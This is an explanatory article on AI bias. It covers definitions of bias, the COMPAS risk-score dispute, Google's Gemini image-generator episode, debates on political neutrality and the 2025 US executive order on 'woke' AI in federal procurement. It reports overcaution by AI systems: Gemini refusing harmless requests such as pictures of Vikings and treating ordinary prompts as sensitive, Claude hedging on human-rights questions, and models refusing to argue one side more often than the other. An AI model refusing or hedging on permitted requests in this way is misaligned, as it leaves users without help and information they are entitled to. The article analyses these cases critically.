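# Is AI bias a matter of values or of fact, and do shared training data give AI models the same beliefs?

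## What it means for an AI system to be biased

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when its outputs depart in a consistent direction from some standard. The standard may be a measured fact, a rule about fair treatment, or a point that someone considers the middle of a political scale. People who use the word often leave the standard unstated. Someone who calls a chatbot biased may mean that it gets crime figures wrong, or that it gets them right but discusses them with a slant that person dislikes. Assessing a charge of bias therefore requires knowing which standard the accuser has in mind. Evidence can often settle whether the system departs from that standard, but evidence alone cannot settle which standard to use.

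Much of the current debate concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. A model may pick up a slant in its training text, and models from different companies may end up with similar beliefs if they are trained on similar text. Here, a model's "belief" means a claim or position that its answers express consistently, whether or not the model has any inner experience.

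The word "bias" came into English from the game of bowls. In a book excerpt in Princeton Alumni Weekly, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly traces it to the 1500s, when players used it for the property that makes a bowl curve as it rolls. Originally, a lead weight on one side of the bowl caused the curve. A weighted bowl curves the same way on every throw, and this regularity still distinguishes bias from random error.

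### Bias as a measurable error

Statistics has the strictest definition. The bias of an estimator, meaning any procedure for guessing a quantity, is its average estimate minus the true value:

Bias = E[estimate] − true value

E stands for the expected value, the average over a very large number of repetitions. If a kitchen scale's typical readings for a 500-gram packet of flour are 508, 510 and 512 grams, they average 510, and the scale has a bias of +10 grams. A second scale with typical readings of 480, 500 and 520 grams has a bias of zero, although two of its three readings are off by 20 grams.

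Statisticians call that scatter variance, and an estimator's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. This comes to 100 + 2.7 = 102.7 for the scale that reads heavy and 0 + 266.7 = 266.7 for the cheap one, so a cook who weighs the flour only once does better with the biased scale. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), a review from Morgan State University, describes the same tradeoff in machine learning. Developers sometimes stop training early, before a model starts to fit the noise in its data, and accept some bias because the variance falls by more than the squared bias rises. Only a well-chosen bias helps, though, and a model with less bias and less variance would be better still.

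In the statistical sense, a chatbot's bias is its average answer minus the true value, so it can be measured only where a true value exists. If someone asks a chatbot a hundred times how many people live in Norway, its bias is the average answer minus the census figure. If they ask a hundred times whether Norway should join the European Union, the answers may well lean one way, but there is no correct answer to subtract. Poibeau (2024) makes this point against attempts to "debias" models in *Bias, Subjectivity and Norm in Large Language Models*. Poibeau argues that removing a bias presupposes a norm, and finds no universal ground truth that could serve as one for opinions, tastes and preferences.

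A researcher could substitute a measurable quantity for the true value, for example by polling Norwegians and subtracting the average Norwegian opinion from the chatbot's. The result would be a valid number, but treating it as bias assumes that a chatbot's opinions should match the national average, and the poll is not evidence that they should.

### Standards that are not true values

The philosophers Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" more broadly, as a neutral term for any deviation from a standard. The standard can be statistical, moral or legal, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the American employment figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions deviate statistically from the population. Whether either deviates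 from a moral norm depends on how jobs ought to be distributed and on how people came to hold them, and the second of these can't be learned from the percentages alone.

Standards can also conflict. A developer building a system to allocate health care may think that past data reflect an unjust pattern, and may adjust the training data towards a juster one. The adjusted data are biased by the statistical standard, but the adjustment is meant to avoid bias by the moral standard. Developers can face a similar choice when the law forbids using a characteristic that helps prediction, because a system that complies will predict less well. For self-driving cars, some people want the passengers protected first and others want every life to count equally, so any design will look biased to someone. Danks and London conclude that an accusation of bias is uninformative unless the accuser names the norm,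 gives the size of the deviation and says why the deviation is objectionable.

*AI biases as asymmetries* points out that if any deviation from a standard counted as bias, every crime would be a bias, because it deviates from the law, and so would an athlete's failure at a tryout. Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) sets a narrower condition, that bias involves "a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness" (quoted in a 2023 review in Public Discourse). A criminal court that sometimes reaches the wrong verdict because the evidence was faulty has made mistakes, but it is biased if its verdicts are wrong because the judge presumes that defendants of one race are guilty. Kelly also requires the norm to be a genuine one, so someone accused of bias can admit departing from a standard but deny that the standard has any authority.

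This explains why arguments about bias rarely end. The two sides may disagree about whether a departure from a norm occurred, whether it was systematic, or whether the norm is genuine. Two people with opposed political views can be equally informed and equally rational, and each is still bound to think the other biased. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) explains how the same account predicts a blind spot. People judge others by their own norms and find departures, then judge themselves by the same norms, find none, and conclude that they are unbiased. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's remark that bias is in the eye of the beholder partly fits this pattern, but Kelly treats the norms as objective, so one of the two people may be right.

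The reviewer of *Bias* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticizes this account by imagining a basketball referee who always calls one kind of foul when the other has occurred, against both teams equally often. That referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. Kelly does say that typical biases violate a symmetry, meaning a requirement to treat like cases alike, and this referee treats the teams alike. Similarly, a chatbot that misdates every politician's speeches is unreliable, but one that misdates only conservatives' speeches is biased, which is worse, even if it makes fewer mistakes in total.

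Johnson prefers a functional definition that implies no blame, on which a bias is whatever lets a system settle on one conclusion when the evidence fits several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, so we see a shaded disc on a flat page as a bump. Learning algorithms need similar assumptions, which computer scientists call inductive biases, because examples alone never determine how to treat a new case. Kelly replied, in *In Defense of Bias*, that many paradigm cases of bias do not involve evidence that fits several conclusions. Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, by contrast, objects to Kelly's allowing any blameless sense of the word. Every language model must be biased in Johnson's sense, but that is not what people are complaining about when they call a chatbot biased. Their complaint needs an account of what the system should have done, which Kelly's definition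 supplies.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-documented dispute over a biased algorithm concerns COMPAS, a much simpler system than a chatbot. COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, gives defendants a score from 1 to 10 that American courts use to predict whether they will reoffend. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Its journalists described their method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 for Broward County, Florida, matched them to public criminal records, and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", and the journalists treated scores above 4 as higher risk. Their counts for the two largest groups were as follows:

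| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, higher score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, higher score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest who had received a higher score. For black defendants, it was 805 out of 1,795. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest who had received a low score. ProPublica based its case on these two rates. Among people with no new arrest, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were far more likely than black defendants to have received a low score.

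Northpointe cited the positive predictive value in the bottom row, which is the share of people with a higher score who were later arrested again. It was about the same in both groups, if anything slightly higher for black defendants, so a higher score meant much the same thing whoever received it. ProPublica answered that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that the score looks very different to a defendant wrongly marked as a future criminal. The two sides were using the same counts to answer different questions. A judge who sees a higher score wants to know how likely the person is to be arrested again, while a defendant who will stay out of trouble wants to know how likely he is to get a higher score anyway.

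Could a better score have satisfied both? Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that it could not, so long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the score makes mistakes. The proof is one line of arithmetic that holds for any group and any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, PPV the positive predictive value, and p the base rate, which is the proportion of the group who reoffend. The formula follows from these definitions. The score flags a fraction 1−FNR of the reoffenders, so correct flags make up p × (1−FNR) of the group. By the definition of PPV, there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so wrong flags make up p × (1−FNR) × (1−PPV)/PPV of the group. Dividing this by 1−p, the share who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

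Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In both groups, a risk score has a PPV of 0.6, so it works equally well by Northpointe's measure, and an FNR of 0.3, so it misses the same share of reoffenders.

- With a base rate of 0.5, there are 500 reoffenders and the score flags 350 of them. A PPV of 0.6 means about 233 wrong flags, which fall on 500 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is about 0.47.
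- With a base rate of 0.3, there are 300 reoffenders and the score flags 210 of them. The same PPV means 140 wrong flags, spread over 700 people who do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 0.20.

The gap in false positive rates follows from the base rates alone, without anyone skewing the score. A designer could close it by letting the score flag more people in the group with the lower base rate, until that group's false positive rate also reached 0.47. But if the score still caught the same share of reoffenders, only about 39 per cent of the people flagged in that group would go on to reoffend, against 60 per cent in the other, so a flag would imply a different chance of reoffending in each group. In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Some critics said ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova found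 that a large imbalance in error rates persisted at a cut-off of 7.

Parts of the dispute were still about facts. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a mistake in how the journalists had built their two-year data set. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent; a simple correction gives 36.2. It also affected the predictive values, but barely changed the false positive and false negative rates ProPublica had relied on. A harder problem is that an arrest is not the same as an offence. ProPublica itself cites a 2013 study of another risk score whose authors suspected that bias in the justice system might distort the measurement of "true" recidivism. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Whether they do is also a question of fact, but court records alone are not enough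 to settle it.

Even if all such errors were corrected, someone would still have to choose a measure. Chouldechova shows why the choice matters with a deliberately crude sentencing rule that gives people with high scores the longest penalty and people with low scores the shortest. Among people who would not have reoffended, the gap in average penalty between the groups is then the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's rates, and penalties of zero or twelve months, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

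*AI biases as asymmetries* suggests balancing error rates where a false alarm or a miss does special damage, and gives pre-trial release as an example. Broward County used COMPAS mainly for that decision, so by this test ProPublica's standard of equal error rates was better than requiring a score to mean the same for defendants of every race. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how bad it is to lock up someone harmless. A judge who thinks a score must above all mean the same for every defendant can accept every number in the table and still reject it. The error rates are facts, but deciding which rate ought to be equal is a value judgement. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one.

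### Three questions for a chatbot

The standard is harder to identify for a chatbot because it answers in sentences. It helps to sort the questions people ask it, and Danks and London's example of the engineers is useful again here.

The share of American aerospace engineers who are women is a matter of fact that can be checked against employment statistics. A chatbot that answers 30 per cent when the figure is 8 has made a factual error. If it overestimates the share of women in every mostly male trade, it is biased in the statistical sense.

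The question "Should universities reserve places for women in aerospace engineering?" is value-laden. Two people can agree on every relevant number and still disagree because one cares more about treating each applicant identically and the other about who ends up in the profession. A chatbot that takes the same side across many wordings of the question has a stance. If its stances on many such questions consistently favor one side, it has a slant. To call that slant a bias, a critic also needs a standard for how a chatbot should answer, such as setting out both cases, declining to take sides, or answering as the public would.

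The question "Does aerospace engineering treat women unfairly?" mixes fact and values. It is partly a factual question about whether employers reject women who are as qualified as the men they hire, and partly a question of values about whether a very low share of women would be unfair even if no employer did this. Many political arguments mix the two in this way, and an assessor who marks a whole answer right or wrong will be grading its values along with its facts.

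Sorting the questions does not reveal every bias. Kelly describes a bias of representation, in which someone misleads by selecting which true facts to present. A chatbot asked the question about unfairness could give a biased answer in which every sentence is true, by citing only the studies that found discrimination or only those that found none.

### How a language model is trained

A model can pick up both errors and slants during training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the longer stage, developers take a very large body of text, called a training corpus, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Pretraining favours statistical regularities in the text over accuracy or ethics, as *AI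 biases as asymmetries* notes, so a common mistake in the corpus can become a common mistake in the model. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and to prefer some answers to others. In one widespread method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They then train the language model to give answers that score well. The model can pick up the preferences of the people who made the comparisons and the values of the company that instructed them. A slant in a finished chatbot may therefore come from the corpus, post-training or both, and two companies with nearly the same corpus can still produce different chatbots.

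A bias that people object to has two broad remedies. A government or a company can control the training data so that a model's answers meet a chosen standard, or developers can build models that differ and let people choose among them. Kelly's observation that a whole can be unbiased even when its parts are highly biased supports the second remedy. The reviewer in Public Discourse illustrates this observation with a trial, where partisan lawyers on both sides make a sound verdict more likely. The analogy is limited because a jury has to hear both lawyers, while a person with a favourite chatbot may only ever use that one.

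## Google's image generator and the claim that bias is in the eye of the beholder

Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot in early February 2024 and stopped the tool from drawing people within three weeks. According to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024), the images that spread on social media included black versions of America's Founding Fathers, a female Pope and a dark-skinned soldier of Nazi Germany. Robertson, in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, described a request for a US senator from the 1800s that returned what looked like black and Native American women, although the first female senator, a white woman, served in 1922. Gemini also refused some requests, including a reporter's for a picture of Vikings, and often refused to draw white people.

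Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, gave Google's explanation in the post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world and may not want, say, football players all of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range would be wrong. Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and treated harmless requests as sensitive. Google also had reason to tune the tool because image generators learn from captioned pictures and tend to exaggerate the stereotypes in them. Robertson cites a Washington Post investigation in which "a productive person" came out white and almost always male, while "a person at social services" came out as a person of colour.

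Critics made two complaints, often together. They said that the images were historically false, and that Google preferred not to show white people, which reflected the company's politics. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* combined the complaints in one sentence, describing historically inaccurate images that often played down or ignored white people. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some responses had "shown bias", but did not say by what standard.

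Evidence can settle the historical complaint. In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured the same fault in two other image generators, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They requested pictures of the people involved in real historical events, with and without an instruction to show diverse groups. Software sorted the faces into seven racial groups, and the researchers compared the results with the historical record. DALL-E 3 was right about whether a group was present 65 per cent of the time without the diversity instruction and about 56 per cent with it. When a language model first looked up the relevant history and added it to the request, accuracy rose to about 69 per cent with the diversity instruction still in place. The labels are imperfect, since a classifier guessed race from faces and human checkers found about 7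 per cent of the historical labels wrong. Still, the experiment suggests that a developer can correct historical pictures without giving up diversity in others.

No such correction exists for "an American woman", one of the prompts that started the row. If six in ten American women are white, four portraits drawn at random from the population would include no white woman about one time in forty (0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026). A generator that hardly ever shows a white woman therefore differs measurably from the population. But Google was trying to show a range of people to users around the world, not to match the American population, and census figures cannot determine which of those aims it should adopt.

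The Australian Academy of the Humanities says conservative commentators seized on technical inaccuracies to prove that a "woke" agenda had taken over Google. Their claim seems half right. Google deliberately favoured showing a range of people, which one can reasonably call a political choice. But it did not intend the images of black soldiers in Hitler's army, which the tool produced because it applied this preference to a request where it made no sense.

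### LeCun's argument

In March 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a broader conclusion from the affair in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He argued that models learn from data that reflect society's biases, so some of their output offends people. Developers then correct the model, and the correction offends other people, sometimes because it gets history wrong. People often disagree about what counts as bias, so no output can satisfy everyone. LeCun concluded that an unbiased AI system is impossible, even with better technology, because "bias is in the eye of the beholder". As a remedy, he proposed a diversity of models, like the diversity of a free press.

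The interviewer, Lex Fridman, suggested that left-leaning engineers were to blame for Gemini. LeCun disagreed, arguing that a big company cannot risk offending too many customers, so it adjusts its products to what its audience will accept. He said some group will see bias whatever the company changes.

LeCun conceded that some facts are indisputable and that a system pushed too far in one direction becomes "non-factual", with black Nazi soldiers as the example. These concessions matter more than he seems to acknowledge. If some facts are indisputable, then on questions of fact a system can look biased to someone without being biased. For example, someone who believes the moon landings were staged will think an accurate chatbot is biased, but that person is mistaken.

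LeCun moves between two conclusions. The first, that no system will be "perceived as unbiased by everyone", is almost certainly true of anything with millions of users. The second, that no system is unbiased, is much stronger. To get from the first to the second, he has to assume that where people disagree about values, none of their standards is correct. Disagreement alone doesn't establish that. People disagreed for centuries about whether slavery was permissible, and few would now say the question had no right answer. LeCun himself observes that science advances when people argue for different opinions until a consensus forms, which would be hard to explain if disagreement meant there was nothing to be right about.

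LeCun could answer that science is different. Scientists can run another experiment, but two people who agree on all the facts about affirmative action may disagree forever, and perhaps the best explanation is that neither is wrong. Poibeau, who finds no universal norm for opinions, takes a similar view and concludes that any attempt to remove bias from a model itself expresses a point of view. Kelly, whose account of bias treats norms as objective, would reject this. LeCun's "absolutely not" is too confident because it depends on a question philosophers have not settled.

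Standards also overlap more than the argument suggests. The nineteenth-century senators offended conservatives who thought Google was erasing white people, but they also offended Robertson, who objected that the pictures erased a real history of race and gender discrimination. Another viral Gemini answer, this one in text, was that it was difficult to say whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm. "Harm" is a value-laden word, but hardly anyone's values make that comparison close. Gemini's later answer described the millions of deaths for which Stalin was responsible.

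People can test some charges of bias even if they disagree about the underlying politics. In August 2026, Euronews' *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026) reported accusations of racism against Google's AI search tool, whose advice differed starkly depending on the nationality a user mentioned. Imperatrice (2026), in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »* ("I am with an Algerian"), repeated the experiment with several models and nationalities. Anyone can run this kind of test by changing one word and comparing the answers. To defend different answers, someone would have to show that the nationality justified them, which is a far more definite question than whether a chatbot is "woke".

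### Who has the authority to choose a standard?

The best defence of LeCun is that even if questions of value have right answers, people disagree about what those answers are, and there is nobody they all accept as entitled to decide. Holding the correct view about how to portray American women would not give a Google executive the right to impose it on everyone who uses Gemini.

Political theorists distinguish the problem of choosing values for AI from that of finding the moral truth. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) describes the view that politics exists to settle, through authority and law, questions that reason and morality cannot. On that view, one can ask whether engineers need outside approval, perhaps from an expert panel or a democratic vote, to build values into an algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) looks for a fair way to choose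 principles for AI when people continue to hold different values. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also presents deciding which values should govern people who disagree as a greater difficulty than making AI conform to human values.

None of the obvious candidates to write the rules is very attractive. Poibeau compares the problem to that of social networks, where private firms decide the limits of free expression if companies write the rules, and people suspect censorship if the state does.

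This defence gives a good reason to doubt that anyone is entitled to certify a chatbot as unbiased for everybody. It doesn't establish LeCun's conclusion, because some chatbot might still in fact be unbiased. Legislatures also have the authority to settle questions of value, and regularly use it, for instance to ban discrimination in hiring. Their laws bind even people who voted the other way. Poibeau accordingly wants developers to eliminate biases that cross legal and ethical lines, and only to soften those that reflect opinion. This is hard to apply to a chatbot used in many countries, since even Europeans and Americans understand freedom of expression differently.

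### Is political neutrality possible?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case than LeCun's. It defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no position is neutral. Moderate views between left and right are political positions too. If one party wants to abolish a benefit and another wants to double it, a chatbot that recommends leaving it alone has sided with the people who like it as it is. *Justice After Identity* points out that a moderate answer may also mislead by hiding the fact that people's judgements fall into clusters with incompatible values behind them.

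This works well against a chatbot that recommends a compromise, but less well against one that sets out both parties' reasons and recommends nothing. The second chatbot still has to choose which reasons to include and how to word them, and it may not do so consistently. *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared models' supposedly neutral texts with the texts the same models wrote for each side of a topic. Where the neutral text fell between the two sides changed with the language of the prompt.

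Saying nothing doesn't avoid bias either, according to Fisher and colleagues, because inaction favours whichever side is already stronger. In international conflicts, they say, a neutral stance often benefits the more powerful nation. A chatbot that refuses to tell members of a minority what their rights are could likewise benefit the stronger side.

But this argument concerns only one kind of neutrality. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the political philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls thought that the three could not all be achieved together, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because schools and other institutions inevitably affect which ways of life flourish. A chatbot whose silence helps the stronger side is not neutral in effect, but its developer may still be neutral in aim if the policy of silence was not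 meant to help anyone.

Fisher and colleagues reply that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intentions, and that consequences are too uncertain to judge. These are reasons why neutrality is hard to verify, but they don't make it impossible, just as the difficulty of proving a judge impartial doesn't make every judge partial. Testers can also often check a language model for unequal treatment without considering intentions. In *Clash of Languages*, refusals to argue against a position outnumbered refusals to argue for one by 2.86 to 1.

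Fisher and colleagues make two further arguments, which are weaker. The first is technical and says that because a model's answers vary, a model that is neutral on average may still be biased in a particular instance. In statistics this is variance rather than bias, although a user who asks only once may not care about the distinction. The second is that the ideal of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. Fisher and colleagues report one possible answer to this, which is to seek neutrality only in how political principles are justified. A government would then defend its rules without claiming that one way of life is better than another. They grant that this may be possible for people who accept the tolerance it rests on.

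Despite their title, Fisher and colleagues don't recommend giving up. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways of approximating it:

| Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Avoidance | The model says something related but does not answer | Even a bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
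| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | The model labels a biased answer as biased | The answer can still influence the reader |
| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Answers cannot suit individual needs |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leanings | Users see fewer opposing views |
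| System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases | Disclosure does not remove the biases |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many models with different biases coexist | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

These may not all be degrees of the same thing. Under uniform neutrality, a socialist and a libertarian get the same answer about rent control, while under reflective neutrality each gets an answer that suits their own views, so a developer who moves towards one moves away from the other. It is also unclear how to measure distance from complete neutrality if no neutral point exists. Some comparisons are still easy to make without locating the exact centre of politics. For example, a model that will criticize politicians of either party is more neutral than one that will criticize only Republicans.

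Someone must also decide which questions call for neutrality. Fisher and colleagues tested several models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and decided in advance what kind of answer they wanted to each type of question. They wanted several viewpoints on questions of political opinion, and GPT-4o gave them 99.3 per cent of the time. They wanted a straight answer to 48 questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and they judged Claude too cautious for giving several viewpoints on 68.8 per cent of them. Their choice is easy to sympathize with, but a government that rejects some of those rights would say that Claude's answers were the neutral ones.

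### Neutrality as equal approval

A more recent proposal makes people's reactions the standard. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, consider the average approval that an answer receives from each side of an issue, s₁ and s₂, on a scale from 0 to 1. They first discard any answer that could be improved for one side at no cost to the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier, and the neutral answer is the one among them with the smallest gap:

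neutral answer = the answer on the Pareto frontier that minimizes |s₁ − s₂|

Without the first step, an answer that both sides detested equally would count as perfectly neutral.

The researchers asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on issues such as abortion, gun control and immigration, and had them rate AI answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. Some answers argued for one side. Others were balanced, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. Averaged over 20 issues, approval was as follows:

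| Type of answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. This is evidence against LeCun's view that changing an answer to please one group must make it look biased to another. People's approval fell surprisingly little when an answer presented both sides instead of agreeing with them. They also rated balanced answers almost as fair as answers that took their side.

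The approval was mild, though. Even the balanced answers averaged slightly below 0.75, which corresponds to "agree" on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one on their own side. Some participants rejected the idea of balance. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin", and no even-handed answer will satisfy someone who thinks that. LeCun's modest claim that no system will seem unbiased to everyone therefore still stands.

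Equal approval is also a standard that someone has to choose. Stray and colleagues defend it partly by its purpose, which is to maintain a source of information that opposing groups can both trust. They acknowledge that one might instead weight each side by its size. They deliberately chose policy questions, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual questions, such as whether the climate is changing. On a factual question, an answer could win equal approval from both sides and still be false.

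## The US order that government AI be both truthful and neutral

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on 23 July, allows US federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and to acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" whose answers are not skewed towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user asks for such judgements or can readily see them.

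The neutrality principle requires a model to be a neutral tool and bars its developer from intentionally building ideological judgements into it. A model that picked up a slant from its training data against its developer's wishes would fail the first requirement, but its developer would not have breached the second. A vendor can apparently sell a model with a built-in political judgement if users can easily find out about it. The order lets vendors disclose these judgements by publishing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question.

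The White House gave three examples to justify the order. One AI model, evidently Gemini, changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's Founding Fathers in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These are different kinds of failure. The historical pictures were factually wrong, the refusals were unequal treatment, and the nuclear answer was a moral judgement, although one that hardly anybody shares.

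The order's definition of DEI mixes facts and values more awkwardly. It includes suppressing facts about race or sex, which is clearly a failure of truthfulness, but also "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Parts of those subjects can be measured, for example by sending employers identical applications under different names and counting the replies. A model that left out such experiments to avoid incorporating these concepts would meet the order's definition of neutrality but fail its truthfulness requirement.

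### From the order to the contracts

The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget, whose director issued guidance on 11 December titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance is mostly about documents. Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. For some uses, such as a chatbot that serves the public, an agency may also ask how the model handles questions open to interpretation, whether any training happened abroad, and how the model performed in the vendor's own bias tests. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vought also told them to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract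 of a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, that vendor must pay for the model's removal.

Vought's guidance neither defines neutrality further nor sets a score that a model must reach. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply it to them. Although the order's leading example is an image generator, it binds only language models, and agencies need to follow the guidance for image tools only "where practicable".

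The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, then tried to write the principles into a standard clause. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft from March, reproduced both principles but left out the exception for judgements that users request or can see. It allowed the government to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" with benchmarks it did not have to disclose. A second draft, in June, no longer gave DEI as the example of a dogma. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, the second draft also listed the ways a developer might introduce ideological content, from selecting training data to writing the system prompt.

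Contractors, many of whom resell or build on models that another company trained, objected that they could not keep such a promise. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a contractors' coalition as saying that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to use widely available tests instead of undisclosed ones.

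GSA largely gave way in the final clause, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause contains no ban on partisan judgements and hardly mentions the principles. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause therefore keeps truth-seeking but drops most of the neutrality requirement. The government may still test for unsolicited ideological content and suspend a model at any time. Formal rulemaking will follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

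The Pentagon kept both principles. On 20 October its contracting office issued templates for writing them into contracts and said compliance was mandatory (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Its buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. The order therefore remains in force, but a company selling to the Pentagon may have to accept an explicit neutrality term that GSA's standard clause no longer contains. Vought's guidance will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

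### Who decides what is neutral

When Trump signed the order, Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quoted him as saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. A calmer argument for the order is that a chatbot that helps draft government advice should, like a civil servant, be equally honest with whichever party is in power, since people of every political persuasion pay for it. The order also doesn't apply to private customers, unlike China's rules for chatbots offered to the public, and it gives vendors latitude in how they comply. Its disclosure requirements would be useful under any president, because an official who knows a model's instructions can better judge its answers.

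Most of the criticism concerns who will apply the standard. Brookings asks what freedom from "ideological dogmas" means in practice, since it surely cannot mean that algorithms must favour discrimination. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could declare some content "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Will that an official might even use the remaining language about accuracy to pressure a vendor, although the final clause leaves less room for this than the drafts did. When the March draft came out, the law firm Baker Botts pointed out that state laws increasingly require companies to test AI systems for unequal treatment of demographic groups, and that the draft offered no way to tell whether such testing was ideological.

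The government, like any buyer, can reasonably set a standard for what it buys, but an administration would be judging neutrality on many disputes in which it takes a side, including disputes about its own policies. The order names one dogma, associated with the left, and none associated with the right. The words "such as" allow officials to add others, but nothing requires them to. Brookings describes Trump's view of equity in AI as the inverse of President Biden's, so an election could change whether a model counts as neutral even if the model stays the same.

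If the government published its tests, outsiders could check whether a model that praises one party unprompted scores as badly as a model that does the same for the other. If the tests stay secret, a vendor whose model fails can't tell whether the model was biased or the government just disliked its answers.

### Can the two demands conflict?

Read literally, the requirements to be truthful and neutral rarely conflict. If one party says that unemployment rose last year and the other says that it fell, a model that gives the correct figure helps one of them, but it has not manipulated anything. The requirements can conflict when a tester measures neutrality by results. Vought suggests that vendors might test pairs of prompts on political topics. Asking a model for a speech in support of each party's tax plan is a fair test. Asking it to defend two contradictory claims about unemployment, and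 marking it down if one defence is weaker, would penalize accuracy.

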